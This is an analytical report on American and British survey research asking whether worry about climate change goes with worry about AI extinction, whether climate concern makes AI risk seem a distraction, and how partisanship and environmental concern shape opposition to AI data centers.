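People who worry about climate change probably also worry about AI, at least when the question is about human extinction, but the evidence is indirect. No American survey seems to have published a correlation or crosstab between concern about AI catastrophe and concern about climate change, or compared environmentalists or climate activists with other people on AI extinction. A few pollsters have asked the same respondents about both but reported only the totals for each question.

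There is little research on how the public sees extinction. *The End of the World*, from the Oregon research institute ORI, describes a project, funded by the National Science Foundation from 2025 to 2028, on public views of disasters such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts and AI. ORI calls the project the first systematic study of the subject and describes the earlier literature as "scanty."

### Why group averages can't answer the question

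Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) infers a link between worry about AI and worry about climate change from an age group's averages, which can't show whether the same people have both worries. Research!America, which promotes medical research, asked people to choose between two statements, that AI will improve their lives or that it presents significant risks to their quality of life. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, 60% chose the risks, compared with 49% of all adults. They were also more likely than other age groups to pick climate change as the nation's most important health issue. Research!America notes that AI's data centers use energy and water, and concludes that "the correlation makes sense."

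As with percentages by party, percentages for an age group don't show whether the same young people gave both answers. Those who picked climate change could even be the least worried about AI. Statisticians call inferring individuals' views from group averages the ecological fallacy.

Even if both age differences are real, they would produce almost no correlation across the population. People aged 18 to 24 are about 12% of adults. To match the national figure, about 47.5% of everyone else must have chosen the risks of AI, a gap of 12.5 points. Assume a generous 20-point gap on climate, with 30% of young adults and 10% of others picking it. If age were the only link, the correlation would be the covariance that the two gaps produce, divided by the two standard deviations:

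(0.12 × 0.88 × 0.125 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.33) = 0.02.

The share of people choosing the risks of AI also did not change steadily with age. People aged 25 to 34, the next youngest group, were the least likely to choose them (37%), while 54% of those aged 55 to 69 did.

### Nine ways for humanity to end

The closest thing to a direct test is a YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11, 2023, which asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI, 42% for an act of God, 37% for an asteroid, 31% for a global inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion. One in 10 were concerned about all nine, and 17% about none.

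If the worries were unrelated, those last two figures would be far lower. About 1 person in 1,500 would be concerned about everything, which is the result of multiplying the nine shares together, and the same calculation for people concerned about nothing gives about 1 in 375. So people who worry about one way for humanity to end tend to worry about others, including some, such as asteroids and aliens, that have no connection with politics or industry.

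YouGov didn't publish the share concerned about both climate change and AI, but its other figures put that share between 15% and 46%. At least 17% were concerned about neither, so at most 83% were concerned about one or both. Since the shares concerned about each issue add up to 98%, at least 15% must have been concerned about both. If the two worries were unrelated, the overlap would be 24%. The link could therefore be anything from moderately negative (phi = −0.36) to very strongly positive (0.89).

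The simplest way to narrow the estimate is to assume that worry about each danger follows a bell curve across the population, and that a general tendency to worry links every pair of dangers equally strongly. If the correlation between any two worries is 0.65, 10% of people would be concerned about all nine dangers and 15% about none, which is close to what YouGov found. The correlation between yes-or-no answers (phi) would be 0.45. About 35% of adults would then have been concerned about both climate change and AI. Two-thirds of the people concerned about climate change would have been concerned about AI, compared with 23% of everyone else.

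That is probably too high. Some respondents give the same answer all the way down a list, which makes every pair of worries look related. Naming a danger also raises concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% were concerned, a smaller share than for five of the nine causes it then listed. Some people may be more alarmed by a list of dangers than others, which would also make their worries look related. In 2023, climate change already divided the parties but AI did not, so some of what drove answers about climate would not have affected answers about AI.

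Age explains little of the link between worry about climate change and worry about AI. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% vs. 30%), and the age gap on climate change was about as large. But if both concerns fell evenly with age, age alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.04 between them.

Unpublished data from other surveys may show whether people who worry about climate change also worry about AI. Rethink Priorities measured worry about AI in Pulse alongside attitudes to several other causes. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reports that 64% of people across 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge and 26% said the same about AI, but it doesn't report how many said both. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* covered AI and, according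 to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024), also asked about the threat from climate change. In 2025, EPIC asked Americans about climate change and about AI's environmental impact, which 72% were at least somewhat concerned about. A link between those two answers would be weak evidence of a link between climate worry and concern about AI catastrophe, because both questions are partly about the environment.

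### Do worries about AI come as a set?

If people have a general tendency to worry, those who worry more about one AI risk should also tend to worry more about others. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a test of this from October 2025 by Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes research and tools on reasoning. The organization recruited 403 Americans online and asked them to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns included job losses, deepfakes, armed drones, superintelligence and the possibility that AI systems suffer. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples.

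All 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could account for many answers, found one factor that accounted for about half of the variation. The second result largely follows from the first, because with 16 items and an average correlation of 0.48, a single factor should account for about (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variation.

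Another American survey had a similar result. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), eight concerns about AI form one scale with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently the items on a scale go together, and for eight items, a value of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46.

Politics explained almost none of the differences in overall concern in the Clearer Thinking study. Travis M. used 12 traits to predict each person's average rating, including age, education, income, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of conservatism. Together they accounted for 8% of the variation. Women and people who described themselves as more spiritual were slightly more concerned, and none of the political measures had a significant effect. Conservatives were a little less worried about two of the 16 items, inequality (r = −0.22) and discrimination (r = −0.16). But a sample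 of 403 people is usually too small to detect a correlation below about 0.10, and the study predates the ideology gap on extinction that YouGov found in September 2026.

Clearer Thinking's factor may measure only worry about AI. Someone who dislikes AI could rate all 16 items highly without worrying about any other danger. The study included no questions about climate change or the environmental effects of AI.

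Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate how likely and how harmful 18 AI risks would be, then looked for groups of risks whose ratings correlated at more than 0.5. Among both voters and experts, ratings of the catastrophic risks, such as the collapse of civilization, correlated with one another. Voters who thought catastrophe more likely also tended to think a financial meltdown and geopolitical conflict more likely, but this pattern was weaker among experts. People who know less about particular risks may rely more on a general feeling about AI, which would make their ratings of different risks more closely correlated.

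### Do unrelated worries go together?

Evidence from outside AI is a better guide to whether climate worry and AI worry would be linked. *Worry About COVID-19 and Other Extreme Events Amongst Educators in Australia* reports correlations between worries about pandemics, extreme weather, bushfires, and critical incidents such as a death or suicide. Worries about bushfires and extreme weather had the highest correlation, 0.52, as expected, since the two often occur together. The other pairs, including pandemics and bushfires, which have no obvious connection, had correlations between 0.30 and 0.42.

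Climate change and AI are about as different as a bushfire and a virus, so a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between ratings of the two seems a reasonable guess. The model of YouGov's list gave 0.65. Answers to extinction questions may correlate more strongly because the outcome is always the same, or the list format may have inflated the figure.

The same pattern appears among people who estimate risks with some care. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), forecasters who saw a higher risk of a biological catastrophe also saw higher risks from AI and nuclear weapons. Their estimates were correlated even for dangers that seemed unrelated. One possible reason is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to become experts on them. That explanation would not apply to a sample of the public, but it suggests that a general outlook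 can shape even expert estimates.

Worrying about many dangers is only partly a matter of being an anxious person. Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions*, combined studies of people aged 18 to 29 and found that eco-anxiety, meaning distress about the environment, correlated at 0.34 with general anxiety and 0.29 with depression. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* reports only a small correlation between climate worry and a questionnaire on general worry, and moderate correlations with fear of weather and storms. If AI worry were as closely related to general anxiety as eco-anxiety is, anxiety alone would produce a correlation of 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12, between the two worries. The correlations among the Australian educators are much higher, so something else must explain most of the link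 between their worries.

Beliefs about the end of the world may partly explain why some people worry about both climate change and AI. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. Each participant read about one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random, including environmental risks such as natural disasters and technological risks such as unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near rated their assigned risk as more severe, as did those who thought humans would cause the end. The relationship remained after controlling for neuroticism and conservatism.

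*End of world beliefs are common* comes close to testing whether people who worry about climate change also worry about AI, but nobody in the study rated both AI and the environment. Billet and colleagues report that end-of-world beliefs predicted reactions to all five kinds of risk, so a person who expects humans to destroy the world could plausibly fear both climate change and AI. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, multiplying the correlation between these beliefs and perceived risk in the environmental group by the same correlation in the technological group would give a rough estimate of how strong a link the beliefs could create.

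### The World Guardians

A correlation for the whole population could also miss a smaller group that worries strongly about both. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) warns that averages can hide groups with different combinations of worries about AI. One attempt to identify such groups found people who worry about both climate change and AI.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents placed themselves on a scale between the two statements in each of 15 opposed pairs. Trippenbach and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping answers with a smaller set of uncorrelated combinations. The first three combinations accounted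 for 49% of the variation in answers.

Next, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to these combinations. The model treats respondents as points from several overlapping clouds, estimates each cloud's center and shape, and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each cloud. The researchers assigned each respondent to their most probable cloud, or segment. They chose 20 segments because that number did best on a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with added complexity.

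Five of the 20 segments were singled out because the people in them were more willing to take civic action and either worried more about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were more exposed to it. One of the five is the World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people who tend to be affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They worry more about climate change than the average respondent and expect AI to make it worse. Of them, 57% worry about AI making decisions in war, and 60% think AI is regulated too little.

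The World Guardians are concerned about climate change as a group, but nothing in the account of the method makes that concern a condition of membership. The link between climate concern and AI concern is also partly a product of selection, because Trippenbach and colleagues chose the five segments for their concerns about AI, among other things. The other 15 segments could include many people who worry a lot about climate change and very little about AI.

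The segment also makes up only roughly 7% of adults in the five countries, so it is weak evidence about everyone else. Even if its members were 20 points more likely than other people to have each worry, and the two worries were unrelated both inside and outside the segment, the correlation across all adults would be about 0.01.

The Tech-Positive Urbanites, another of the five segments, worry about AI for different reasons. These 20.2 million people use AI heavily and trust it more than most people, but they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost all of their work. The concerns Trippenbach and colleagues report for them are about jobs, money, bias and children. People can be very worried about AI without being particularly interested in the environment.

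### Views of climate scientists and AI scientists

Annenberg researchers have asked the same questions about climate science and AI science, though the questions were about scientists rather than dangers. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked adults to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5 about, for example, whether scientists in a field are trustworthy, share the respondent's values and avoid unintended consequences. They asked 1,538 people about climate science in November 2023, then asked 1,555 people about AI science in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025.

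AI scientists got worse ratings than climate scientists. The largest difference was on unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored 2.33 in 2025 against 2.99 for climate scientists. Views of AI were also much less tied to politics. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate science, but only 7% in views of AI science in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Adding the media outlets people followed raised the share to 49% for climate and 7% for AI in 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter concludes that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet."

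In 2025, liberals viewed climate scientists 1.32 points more favorably than conservatives did and, surprisingly, also viewed AI scientists 0.28 points more favorably. Because liberals also worry more about climate change, politics would have tended to give climate worriers a slightly better opinion of AI scientists. The effect would have been weak, because ideology's correlations with views of climate and AI scientists were 0.56 and 0.14 (the square roots of 0.31 and 0.02), and their product is 0.08.

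These surveys were done before liberals became more worried than conservatives about AI extinction, so politics may now have the opposite effect. Trust in AI scientists is also a poor measure of concern about AI catastrophe, because someone can think AI researchers are competent and honest and still fear what they build. Walter and colleagues didn't report whether the same people viewed both fields alike. They drew their surveys from one panel and published the data, so the responses of people who took part in both November 2023 and February 2024 could partly answer that question.

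### Three explanations for a link

The same people could worry about both climate change and AI because they tend to worry about many things, because of their politics, or because of values such as distrust of industry. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in their other worries.

If a general tendency to worry explains the link, worry about AI should correlate about as strongly with worry about climate change as with worry about asteroids, among both Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's data on nine threats fit this explanation best.

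Politics alone would produce only a weak correlation between worry about climate change and worry about AI. Even in September 2026, after the ideology gap on AI extinction had opened, it would be about 0.09, the product of the two worries' correlations with political outlook (0.14 and 0.65). Politics can also make people who have one worry less likely to have another. In *The Role of Personality, Political Attitudes and Socio-Demographic Characteristics*, conservatives were more afraid of refugees (r = 0.31), liberals were more afraid of climate change (r = 0.20), and ideology was unrelated to fear of the coronavirus. By the same multiplication, politics would produce a correlation of −0.06 between fear of refugees and fear of climate change.

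The evidence on values concerns AI in general. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and skepticism about technology were important influences on attitudes to AI in a survey of 3,524 American adults. A person who distrusts large companies might blame oil companies for warming and AI companies for recklessness. World Guardians fit this pattern in that they tend to mistrust AI developers. If distrust of industry is the main link, worry about AI should correlate more strongly with worry about pollution or unsafe products than with worry about asteroids. But these values need not all affect worry about AI and climate change in the same way. For example, a person who is skeptical of new technology might be no more worried than anyone else about climate change.

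A regression could separate these explanations if one survey covered all of them. It would predict each person's AI catastrophe concern from their climate concern, their average worry about unrelated dangers, their party and ideology, their trust in industry, and traits such as age, sex, education and religion. The coefficient on climate concern would measure the link that the other variables don't explain.

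*Credible Threat* reports a survey of about 3,200 Americans on the coronavirus and climate change. For each danger, people who saw a greater threat were more in favor of government spending on research to reduce it, after controls for political orientation, moral concerns, demographics and how well people thought the risk was understood. *Credible Threat* also discusses the idea of a "finite pool of worry," in which people can only worry so much, so one danger crowds out another. If that were the main influence on responses to YouGov's list of nine threats, it would be hard to explain why one person in 10 was concerned about all of them.

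The quality of the general worry measure matters most. Suppose climate worry and AI worry correlate at 0.45, and each correlates at 0.60 with a person's true level of general worry. The correlation that remains after controlling for general worry is

(0.45 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.14.

If the survey measures general worry with one or two questions, and half of the variation in the answers is noise, the correlations of 0.60 fall to about 0.42 and the remaining correlation rises to 0.33. A researcher could mistake that for a special connection between worry about climate and worry about AI, when most of it is general worry that the survey failed to measure. Asking about several unrelated dangers, such as asteroids, house fires and car accidents, would measure general worry better than asking about one.

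The survey should also ask about climate change and AI in random order, because a question about one may affect the answer about the other. It would need about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.10, and more to check whether the link is the same in both parties. YouGov's 2023 poll asked 1,000 people, whose party and age YouGov knew, about nine threats. Its data could already be used for most of this analysis, but not the part about trust in industry.

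## Do people who care most about climate change see AI risk as a distraction?

People can worry about both climate change and AI and still think attention to AI comes at the expense of climate. A small minority of Americans give climate change as a reason for not making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. No published survey seems to show that people who care a lot about climate change are more likely than others to dismiss AI risk. Polls that make people choose between threats are weak evidence of this, because people have to choose even if they worry about both.

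### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults about the statement in early June, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

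For the follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 other Americans through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and asked them to explain their answers. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some explanations counting toward more than one.

The most common theme, in 36% of the explanations, was that other priorities mattered more. In 23%, people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they said it was not a threat yet. About 9% mentioned that humans would stay in control, and the same share mentioned AI's benefits. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. The statement did not mention climate change, but people often brought it up. One wrote, "I think climate change is a closer problem." Another wanted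 resources for AI to go to climate change and social movements instead.

Only the second of these comments treats AI as a distraction. Most of the others were about order or timing, and 8% of explanations combined "other priorities" with "not yet." Someone who ranks AI low because it seems decades away could rank it higher as the technology improves, without caring less about the climate. AI can do far more now than it could in 2023, so fewer people may find "not yet" convincing.

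Of the people below the median age of 30, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of those above it. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.003), but the researchers compared several groups without predicting which would differ, so they advise confirming it in a larger survey. They think the difference makes sense because many of these answers referred to climate change or other progressive causes.

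The 36% is a share of those who disagreed. It amounts to about 123 people, or 11% of the whole sample, and only some of them mentioned climate change. The sample was unweighted, so the 11% is not a national estimate.

A larger problem is that the researchers analyzed only the explanations of people who disagreed. Those who agreed may have cared about climate change just as much. If so, climate concern made no difference to whether people agreed, even though some gave it as their reason for disagreeing. People also don't always know why they hold a view. Someone who finds AI extinction far-fetched may cite a cause they care about to justify their answer.

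In The Argument's poll, almost all the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely left AI out of their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). They can't all be climate activists, so people can see a danger from AI and still put other issues first without being especially concerned about climate change.

### Which threats people name

Climate change ranks well above AI when people have to choose the most likely causes of human extinction. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and a person checked the sorting. YouGov has instead let people pick up to three causes from a list.

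| Survey | Country | Format | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Britain | Up to three from a list | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| Elsey and Moss, summer 2024 | Britain | Three in own words | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | United States | Up to three from a list | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |

People chose AI more often when it was on a list than when they wrote their own answers, even though those who wrote their own usually gave more answers. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, and that others think of it but worry about looking silly.

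In Britain, the share picking AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT (YouGov, 2023). The American figure of 16% in 2025 can't show a change since 2023, because the 2023 figure is British.

The British series gives one reason to doubt that concern about one threat reduces concern about another. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share picking nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%, but the share picking climate change barely changed, from 42% to 41% (YouGov). Over the following 15 months, AI rose by 10 points and climate change fell by 3. People could add a threat without dropping another because many had not used all their picks. In the American poll, people who named any cause picked 2.3 on average.

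### Why choosing makes worries compete

A forced-choice question makes people pick a few items from a list, so choosing one leaves fewer picks for the others. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if everyone must pick exactly three of k items and all the items are equally popular.

Code each item as 1 for people who picked it and 0 for people who didn't. Each person's codes add up to 3. Because that total is the same for everyone, its variance is zero. The variance of a total is also the sum of the items' variances and of the covariances between them, counting each pair twice. If v is the variance of each item and c is the average covariance between two items, then

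k × v + k × (k − 1) × c = 0.

The average correlation is c / v, which equals −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of items. It is −0.09 with 12 items and −0.25 with five. The number of picks cancels out, so the result is the same whether everyone must pick two items or four.

The formula doesn't depend on how people feel, so the average correlation would be −1/(k − 1) even if everyone who feared one threat feared all the others just as much. Two items can be positively correlated, but then other pairs must have more negative correlations to keep the average the same.

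When a survey makes people choose between two risks, the correlation between choosing one and choosing the other is −1. YouGov came close to this in January 2022 by asking Britons whether an environmental or a technological cause of extinction was more likely. Among Labour voters, 63% chose the environment and 22% technology, compared with 44% and 31% of Conservative voters. Labour voters may have feared technology just as much as Conservatives did and feared climate change more.

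A question that allows only one answer also creates strong negative correlations between popular items. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Nobody could choose both, so the correlation between the two answers had to be

−(0.42 × 0.04) / √(0.42 × 0.58 × 0.04 × 0.96) = −0.17.

This says nothing about whether people who fear nuclear war are less afraid of AI.

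YouGov's "up to three" question has a weaker version of the problem because people can pick fewer than three issues, and those who pick more issues overall raise the correlations.

The format can also distort party gaps. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI (YouGov). Republicans were also more likely to choose AI in Rethink Priorities' single-answer question, by 6% to 3%. In Britain, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, and Elsey and Moss suggest that leaving out climate change may have given them room for a less obvious answer.

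In the American poll, this effect is probably small. Democrats made 164 picks per 100 people for causes other than climate change, and Republicans made 185. If Democrats had also made 185, in the same proportions, 13.5% of them would have picked AI instead of 12%. That would close only about a quarter of the 6-point gap between the parties. The rest could be chance, since the gap's margin of error is about 7 points.

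In the same poll, adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to pick climate change (49% vs. 26%) and AI (21% vs. 11%), even though the format makes the two issues compete. These figures don't suggest that young people's climate concern crowds out concern about AI, so the young people who cited other priorities in 2023 may be unusual for their age group.

Elsey and Moss corrected for the format in two ways. They applied a mathematical transformation, designed for parts that must add up to a fixed total, to the 1,302 people who gave exactly three answers. They also shuffled the answers 1,000 times, without changing how often each threat appeared or how many threats each person listed. Shuffling breaks any real link between threats, so a link in the original data is notable only if it is stronger than nearly all of those in the shuffled data.

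They found few links worth reporting and highlighted none between climate change and AI. That is some evidence against strong competition between the two. But only about 130 people named AI, and the data record only whether people named a threat, not how much they feared it, so the analysis could have missed a modest link in either direction.

### Ratings have the opposite bias

AI comes closer to climate change when people rate each threat separately than when they have to choose between them. On YouGov's 2023 list of nine threats, which people rated separately, AI was 6 points behind climate change. In the August 2025 poll, where people had to choose, climate change got twice as many picks as AI.

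Ratings have their own bias, which is that some people rate everything high. Suppose this habit accounts for 20% of the variation in every rating and has nothing to do with how worried people really are. Two worries with no connection would then correlate at 0.20. If the true correlation were −0.10, because people who worried about one threat worried slightly less about the other, the ratings would show

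0.20 + 0.80 × (−0.10) = 0.12.

Worries that compete a little would look as if they went together.

Subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings to correct for general worry brings back the bias of the forced-choice question. The adjusted ratings add up to zero for everyone, so if they have equal variances, their average correlation is again −1/(k − 1). Controlling for a separate measure of the general worry factor avoids this problem.

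### Does reading about AI extinction reduce other concerns?

An experiment avoids both biases, because randomly assigned groups should contain similar shares of people who rate everything high. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

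Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

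As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could be chance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The results for impact are less clear. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. The June p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so that experiment alone makes a drop of more than 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points,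 with a margin of about 0.2. A small distraction effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely. In a University of Zurich (2025) statement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about climate change. They make the idea of a finite pool of worry less plausible, but existential and immediate risks are both dangers of AI. Reading that AI might destroy humanity can make people warier of AI in general, which could hide some loss of concern about its immediate risks. Headlines about AI would not raise concern about climate change in the same way, so climate change could lose attention even though AI's present harms did not.

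Hoes and Gilardi also tested the effect of AI headlines, not whether concern about climate change lowers the priority people give to AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to read about climate change or an unrelated subject and then ask them about AI. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and it would measure only what people think a few minutes after reading. Hoes and Gilardi did measure how important participants considered other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the results. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the extinction headlines changed those answers.

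Work on the risk of extinction from AI could displace work on climate change even if most voters worried about both, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against a simple version of the distraction argument but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make its documented harms, including environmental ones, less visible.

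## Do data centers tie attitudes to AI to attitudes to the environment?

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, use a lot of electricity, and many use a lot of water, so people can object to them on environmental grounds whatever they think of AI. People who worry about the environment are more likely than others to oppose data centers, and Democrats worry more than Republicans about the centers' environmental effects. But most Republicans also oppose having one nearby, often for reasons that have little to do with the environment.

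### Concern about AI's environmental impact

In 2025, Democrats and Republicans were fairly close in their concern about AI's effect on the environment. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) describes a September survey of 3,154 adults, run with the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC. In it, 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but EPIC reports that the gap was smallest on AI, at 13 points. Geman's Axios article on the poll puts the shares at 49% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans.

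The gap may have been small because few people had thought much about the subject. In December 2025, most of the 1,000 registered voters polled by Navigator, a progressive polling project, had heard little or nothing about new data center construction. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 36% would support a data center in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. Republicans favored one by 15 points, while Democrats opposed one by 5.

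AP-NORC and EPIC repeated their poll in July 2026 with 3,424 adults. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that the share who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact had risen from 41% to 53%. The share was about two-thirds among Democrats and about 4 in 10 among Republicans (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). The party gap had roughly doubled, to about 25 points, and nearly all of the change came from Democrats. The rise among Republicans was about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if each party made up a third of both samples.

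In the same 2026 survey, 68% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause of climate change. That 34-point gap is still wider than the partisan gap on AI's environmental impact, but the difference between the two gaps was much larger a year earlier.

### Party or environmental worry?

Gallup has the best evidence on whether party or worry about the environment matters more. In its March 2026 survey, 71% opposed building an AI data center in their area and 27% favored it. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* breaks down the opposition by both factors. Among people who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of those who did not worry.

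In Gallup's crosstabs, 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were opposed. The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans was smaller than the 26-point gap between people who were worried about the environment and people who weren't. For overall opposition to be 71%, about 73% of adults must have been in the worried group. That gives a correlation (phi) of 0.25 between environmental worry and opposition, about twice the correlation for party (0.13).

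Party can't explain most of the 26-point difference between people who worry about the environment and people who don't. Even if every worried person were a Democrat and every unworried person a Republican, party alone would produce a difference of only 12 points. But environmental worry could explain most of that 12-point party gap. If Democrats were 40 points more likely than Republicans to worry about the environment, worry would account for 0.40 × 26, or about 10, of those points.

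Gallup's measure is worry about the quality of the environment, which is broader than worry about climate change. Republicans are far more likely to worry a great deal about polluted drinking water than about global warming, so a Republican in Gallup's worried group may have been thinking of local water pollution. No 2026 poll seems to have published a breakdown of opposition to data centers by concern about climate change.

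The parties were much further apart when Gallup asked how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers. Among Democrats, 56% worried a great deal, compared with 27% of Republicans. Since 63% of Republicans opposed a local data center, at least 36% of all Republicans opposed one without worrying a great deal about the environmental impact. The equivalent minimum among Democrats is 19%.

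The table shows the same pattern in other polls, with phi calculated from each pair of shares.

| Answer | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact | Geman | September 2025 | 49% | 36% | 13 | 0.13 |
| Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | Pew Research Center | January 2026 | 50% | 31% | 19 | 0.19 |
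| Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs | Pew Research Center | January 2026 | 44% | 33% | 11 | 0.11 |
| Worry a great deal about data centers' environmental impact | Gallup | March 2026 | 56% | 27% | 29 | 0.29 |
| Oppose a local data center | Gallup | March 2026 | 75% | 63% | 12 | 0.13 |
| Oppose a local data center | Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | 78% | 56% | 22 | 0.23 |
| Oppose a local data center | CBS News exit poll | November 2026 | 87% | 62% | 25 | 0.29 |

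The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), a survey of 8,512 adults. Among Democrats, 66% of liberals thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderates and conservatives, a wider gap than the one between the parties. Republicans differed little by ideology.

Gallup and Quinnipiac polled in the same month, and their gaps on local opposition differ by 10 points, but sampling error could account for that. The November gap covers only people who voted, who tend to be more partisan than other adults. A poll that repeated its question gives firmer evidence that the gap is growing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), a Politico/Public First poll found that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose between January and July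 from 33% to 53% among Harris voters and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters, widening the gap from 7 points to 20.

### Different reasons for the same answer

In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65% of 1,397 adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% supported one. When interviewers read opponents three possible reasons and let them choose any that applied, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Because 11% chose none of the three, at least 47% of opponents must have chosen both electricity costs and water use (72 + 64 − 89), so the two groups largely overlap.

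The reasons people give in their own words look more environmental. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers an open-ended question in April, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and only about one in five mentioned economic effects such as higher utility bills. People readily agree that electricity costs are a concern when an interviewer names them, but fewer mention them unprompted. The answers "water" and "energy" are also ambiguous, since someone who says "energy" may be thinking of carbon emissions, power cuts or their next bill.

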